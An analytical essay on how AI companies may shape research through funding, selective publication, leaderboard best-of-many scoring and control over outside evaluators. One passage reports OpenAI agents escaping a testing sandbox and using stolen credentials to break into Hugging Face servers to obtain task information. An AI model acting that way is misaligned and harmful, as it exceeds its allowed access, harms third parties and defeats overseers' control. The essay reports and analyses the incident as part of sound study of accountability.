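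Victor Kumar (2026), in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, argues that philosophers need disclosure too, even though readers can check an argument on the page in a way that they can't check an experiment. Readers can't see which questions an author decided not to ask, or whether a fairer author would have given an objection more space. But Kumar denies that industry money is the main source of bias in AI ethics. Most of the literature is critical of AI, and Kumar argues that criticism is easier to publish and to win grants for. Academics also have reasons to resent a technology that has disrupted their teaching and may lower their status. On this view, a few industry-funded enthusiasts make the field slightly more balanced.

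Callender replied that industry-friendly work can be influential even when it is a minority of the research. Public and non-profit bodies paid for most of the research linking tobacco to lung cancer, and only a handful of scientists led the denial of climate change, yet in both cases the industry-friendly work disproportionately influenced politicians and the media. Kumar answered that professional and social incentives still distort philosophy more than industry funding does, and in the opposite direction.

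Kumar and Callender are partly discussing different audiences. Kumar's argument is about the balance of the literature, which matters most to people who read widely in it. Callender's argument is about people who see only the part that someone brings to their attention, and the propagandist model supports the claim that a minority of results can mislead them. But in Callender's examples, we know that the industry was wrong. Many questions in AI ethics have no settled answer, so comparing them with those examples can't show that the funded minority is mistaken.

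Counting critical papers also doesn't show whether funding has skewed a field, because criticism of AI can serve an AI company's interests. Kumar's example is research on existential risk, which companies fund and which may help them by making their technology seem immensely powerful. A paper blaming users for relying too much on chatbots would also count as critical, but it might draw attention away from how companies design the chatbots.

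Patrick Lin, a philosopher who signed the letter, asked whether authors would have to declare every conference that had paid their travel expenses, and warned that excessive paperwork could discourage submissions. O'Connor replied that inconvenience was no reason to leave industry influence hidden, and Callender recalled that drug companies had once treated doctors to trips to Paris and the Bahamas. Another commenter, J.P. Loo, suggested a register that authors could update and cite in each paper, which would address much of Lin's concern.

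Kumar also fears that disclosure will lead to bans or informal punishment. Callender says the letter asks only for transparency, though he thinks refusing money is justified in special cases such as tobacco. He also mentions intermediate measures. For example, the University of California can accept tobacco money only after a special review.

### What disclosure can correct

Disclosures help readers decide when to look for independent confirmation, and help editors find reviewers without ties. A public agency also needs them to follow Holman and Bruner's better funding policy, because it can't discount industry-funded work without knowing which work that is. These uses all require accurate disclosures, but the social media study suggests that unchecked ones are often inaccurate. Journals would need to verify at least some disclosures, and to ask for them from editors and reviewers as well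 as authors.

Even perfect disclosure would leave industrial selection largely in place. Readers would know that a company had paid for a paper, but not which other researchers it had turned down or what they might have found. Disclosure also can't supply the missing research on a neglected cause, which requires independent money for the topics and methods that companies avoid.

O'Connor and Freeborn want science funding to be more separate from industry wherever a company's interests conflict with public health. In AI research, access would be harder to separate from industry than funding. Another donor can replace a company's grant, but outside researchers still need the company's permission to study its unreleased models or internal records.

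## Do AI companies filter the research they publish and promote?

AI companies do much of the research on their own products, and outsiders seldom learn what goes unpublished. In Weatherall and colleagues' model, filtering misleads people when results vary by chance, policy makers see only some of the results, and the propagandist knows which answer is favourable. AI research can easily meet the first two conditions, but it is less obvious which answer an AI company would want.

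### Which answer favours an AI company?

Cigarette makers always gained from evidence that smoking was harmless, but which findings help an AI company depends on the audience. The company would like regulators to believe that its models are safe, and customers and investors to believe that they are powerful. In *AI companies have hijacked academic norms*, Yates (2026) accuses the companies of using scientific publications to generate hype before their stock market listings, while agreeing that the tools are "wonderfully powerful".

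Evidence of danger can make a technology seem powerful, and it can also help a company if it leads to rules that large firms can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate a large share of white-collar work. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was trying to shape regulation to its own advantage. A company that sincerely believed its technology was dangerous would issue the same warnings, so the warnings alone don't show whether the accusation is true.

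Filtering is harder to recognise in AI research than it was in tobacco research, because whether a result is favourable to the company depends on the decision and the audience. A reader who knew that a cigarette company had chosen the evidence also knew which way to correct for it. But a study showing that a model is good at breaking into computers might help its developer win a defence contract and hurt it at a hearing on whether to allow the model's release.

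Some narrower questions do have an answer that clearly favours the company. Every company wants its model to rank highly, and a company facing regulation would rather not find that its product destroys jobs. Evidence of filtering is easiest to interpret on these questions.

### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method then estimates each model's strength from its wins, its losses and the strength of its opponents. On the resulting scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the contests between them.

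Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million contests involving 243 models. They found that companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They counted another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. They found none from academic laboratories.

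The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much luck affects scores. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

A company that can choose among scores benefits from this variation even if all its versions are equally good. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, the scores have a standard deviation of about ten points. On average, the better of two such scores will then be about six points too high, the best of ten about 15, and the best of 27 about 20.

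LMArena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the gap between the identical copies is within the expected statistical error. That is true, but a company exploits this same error when it picks its best score. LMArena's better reply is that people keep voting after a model's release, so a lucky score moves back towards the model's true score. If as many people vote after the release as before it, the lucky part of the score should roughly halve. LMArena puts the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as more votes arrive.

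Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while another gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objects that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much variation the researchers assumed. When the versions actually differ, part of the gain reflects a better model, and choosing the best version is ordinary product development.

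The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an undisclosed policy that helped a few preferred companies. LMArena says it published the policy in March 2024 and any developer may use it. The study's lead authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena, in its first reply, skipped the most interesting point, that companies could leave their other scores unpublished. For companies that test more than ten versions at once, LMArena has since promised to label a score "provisional" until it has 2,000 fresh votes.

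This is close to biased production, since the votes are genuine and the company chooses which result people see. But the leaderboard measures how much people like a model's answers, which is little evidence of whether the model is safe. Outside votes also help correct an inflated leaderboard score, while the policy makers in Weatherall and colleagues' model have no such correction. If a company privately ran the same safety test on many versions of a model and published the best result, there would be no outside votes to correct it.

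### Disputes over what staff may publish

Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, Cunningham wrote that the economic research team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's account of a *Wired* investigation. Anonymous sources told *Wired* that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on economic harms such as job losses, and preferred to promote positive findings. One was that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. At least one other member of the team left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that the team's head reported to Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs and is known for political damage control.

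OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, and that this work covered disruption as well as benefits. In an internal message, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes" because it was itself putting AI into the world.

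These accounts describe pressure on topics and tone but don't identify a finished study that OpenAI refused to release. Miles Brundage, who was OpenAI's head of policy research when he left in 2024, also complained of publishing constraints, but he attributed them to the company's high profile and to people reviewing its output from many angles. A company that reviews everything cautiously will also hold back some favourable work.

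In April 2025, the *Financial Times* cited seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists who said the laboratory had made publication harder in order to protect its competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers delayed some papers for up to six months and blocked others, including comparisons unfavorable to Google's Gemini models. DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

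Blocking unflattering comparisons fits biased production, but DeepMind also blocked some papers that revealed weaknesses in rivals' systems, apparently to avoid seeming hostile. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* names OpenAI's models as an example. A company trying only to look better than its competitors would have published those papers. It might block them if it wanted to persuade legislators that AI in general is safe, but a wish to avoid quarrels explains the decision just as well.

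Withholding research distorts the picture when the decision to publish depends on the result. Suppose a company runs 100 evaluations of its models and 20 reveal a serious problem. If it withholds half of all the evaluations at random, to protect trade secrets, readers will see about ten problems among 50 evaluations, which is still about 20%. If it withholds only half of the bad results, readers will see ten problems among 90 evaluations, or 11%. Hiding ten results can therefore mislead people more than hiding 50. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company's decision to publish depended on the result.

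*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from social media. Facebook employees published a study suggesting that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. Hate speech was falling on other platforms at the same time, so the apparent effect could have been a coincidence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on a measure that failed, and think the company probably tried other measures first. Their suspicion is reasonable, but it can't be confirmed without the company's records.

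Leaked records provide firmer evidence. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents that they said showed the company hiding research on risks to children, including those using its virtual reality headsets. They also said that Meta had deleted evidence and that its lawyers had advised researchers against collecting sensitive data. Meta said any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. If the employees are right, the lawyers' advice went further than biased production, because nobody can later leak or demand a study the company never did.

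Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru for refusing to retract a paper on problems with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Google said in 2020 that she had resigned. The paper appeared in 2021 with Gebru as an author, so its argument still reached the public.

### Do companies cite only the studies that suit them?

To show that a company shares research selectively, one has to find an outside study it promoted and a comparable, less favourable one it left out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that AI companies have promoted research on better crop yields, medical diagnosis and automated scientific discovery. That alone doesn't show selective sharing, since these benefits may well be real and most people expect a company to advertise them.

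OpenAI's correspondence with Congress also falls short of this test. In the summer of 2026, Representative Greg Casar asked the company about security incidents involving its models. According to a follow-up letter from his office, OpenAI referred him to its own publications and to independent assessments by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Casar objected that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for. His objection is about access to the underlying evidence, and the assessments examined a serious failure by OpenAI's agents, so a company looking for flattering research would be unlikely to cite them.

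Companies can also influence legislators without citing research at all. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes an analysis of 100 news stories about four major AI policy events between 2023 and 2025. The researchers found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate influence. The most common included contentious interpretations of existing laws and attempts to shape the debate with claims such as "regulation stifles innovation". News stories are poor evidence about selective sharing, because a journalist would have to notice which studies a lobbyist had failed to mention. The study therefore cannot show that selective sharing is rare, though it gives a reason to take other forms of influence seriously.

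None of these cases amounts to an AI company doing what the tobacco committee did with its pamphlet. A proper test would compare the studies companies cite in submissions to governments with all the relevant studies available at the time.

### Companies that publish bad news about themselves

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

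The propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model would never disclose anything damaging, so one such disclosure is enough to show that a company is not following the same rule. OpenAI's disclosure is also a poor advertisement for powerful technology. Casar wrote in his letter that it revealed "improper sandboxing", meaning that the company had failed to isolate the agents properly, which would put off most customers.

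But a company can publish some bad news and withhold the rest. Readers who see five damaging findings can't tell whether the company made five and published them all or made 20 and published a quarter of them. OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in is also weaker evidence of its candour than a report on a flaw that only its own staff could have found, because another company had suffered the break-in and could have revealed it.

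Some politicians doubted that OpenAI had revealed everything even about this incident. In a 9 September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited new reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI "may have limited an independent audit" and that the agents' operation was broader than the company had acknowledged. This is an allegation, but it concerns the main weakness of voluntary disclosure, which is that the company decides what investigators can see.

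The investigation later became part of a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and he said that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. Their joint letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify what information was involved. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts.

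The public facts don't settle who is right. METR had already published its report, so the dismissals did not prevent its release, but they could still affect later investigations. The three researchers feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals would discourage staff from disagreeing openly about safety. If employees become afraid of telling evaluators too much, bad news may stay inside a company even if no manager decides to suppress it.

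Evaluators' freedom to publish is also under negotiation. In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators working inside them might carry trade secrets to rivals. Information that a company regards as secret can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risks, as Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) explains, so a redaction made for commercial reasons can remove a safety finding.

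Both companies qualified this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). One of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

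### Finding out what is missing

Medicine deals with unpublished studies partly through registers, in which researchers record a trial before they know its result. A register for AI research wouldn't force a company to publish anything, but it would show readers how many studies went unpublished. The careful reader in the 20-study example used that number to work out the truth from five misleading results.

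Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that journals rarely require researchers to register technology studies, even experiments on users' health and well-being. They suggest legally requiring companies to disclose what experiments they are running, if not the results, and possibly to release internal research after a fixed period. They acknowledge that companies might respond by doing less research. Requiring companies to run certain tests would reduce that risk.

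LMArena's leaderboard would be an easy place to start, because LMArena already has a record of every private test. Singh and colleagues want it to publish all scores permanently and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena's policy is to publish scores only for models that the public can use. It could still state how many versions a company tested before choosing one, so that readers could judge how much of the score might be due to luck.

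Tests that a company runs on its own computers are harder to register because developers may test a model constantly during training, and a register of every run would be too long to be useful. It would make more sense to register the tests that a company relies on when it decides to release a model or makes public claims about its safety. The company would have to register these tests in advance and record every repetition. Otherwise, it could try versions of a test in private until the model passed one.

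Rehearsal can also undermine preregistration, in which researchers publish a time-stamped plan of their hypotheses and analysis. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies can try out designs privately and preregister one that they expect to give a convenient answer. Researchers also depart from their plans. One study from a collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 US election disclosed about three dozen departures. It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced such content during the research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while someone measures their pollution. The journal's editors and reviewers did not know about the measures when they assessed the work.

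A plan also doesn't ensure that a company applies the same standard of proof to benefits and harms. In a 2010 study of well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with a p-value below 0.1 as evidence of a benefit. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect.) In the election research, people who stopped using the platform appeared less likely to vote for Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for testing many outcomes, the figure rose to 0.076, and the researchers treated the effect as not significant, although it would have passed the 2010 threshold. The comparison shows how much a conclusion can depend on a threshold that a company helps to choose. It doesn't prove bias, because testing many outcomes produces false positives and correcting for them is good practice.

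Some journals offer registered reports, in which they review a study's plan and promise to publish the study whatever the results. This should prevent biased production, but a company that already holds the data can check the results before deciding whether to propose the study. Independent researchers may also find it harder than companies do to meet standards for preregistration and open data. They often have to reanalyse existing data, which some advocates of preregistration consider unsuitable for it, and a platform's terms may forbid them to share the data. Journals that reward these practices could therefore end up favouring companies' research.

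Outsiders could check results themselves if they had access to the right data. Researchers in Meta's Social Science One programme waited almost two years for a dataset, and had published several papers before anyone discovered that it lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that the error was deliberate, but the programme's researchers had nothing to check the data against. In a later project, Meta agreed to give four laboratories data on teenage users, but barred them from requesting the content that the teenagers had seen. Its own research had found that such content mattered. In the feeds of teenagers with body image problems, 10.5% of the content was related to eating disorders, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers.

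Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose "clean rooms", secure facilities where researchers can analyse sensitive data without taking copies away. Independent boards would decide who may enter. The European Union's Digital Services Act has begun to require access to platform data, though its effectiveness is uncertain. Evaluators working inside AI companies could do similar work on unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose those evaluators themselves, but an independent board could do so instead, and could also decide whether a proposed redaction protects a trade secret or hides a risk.
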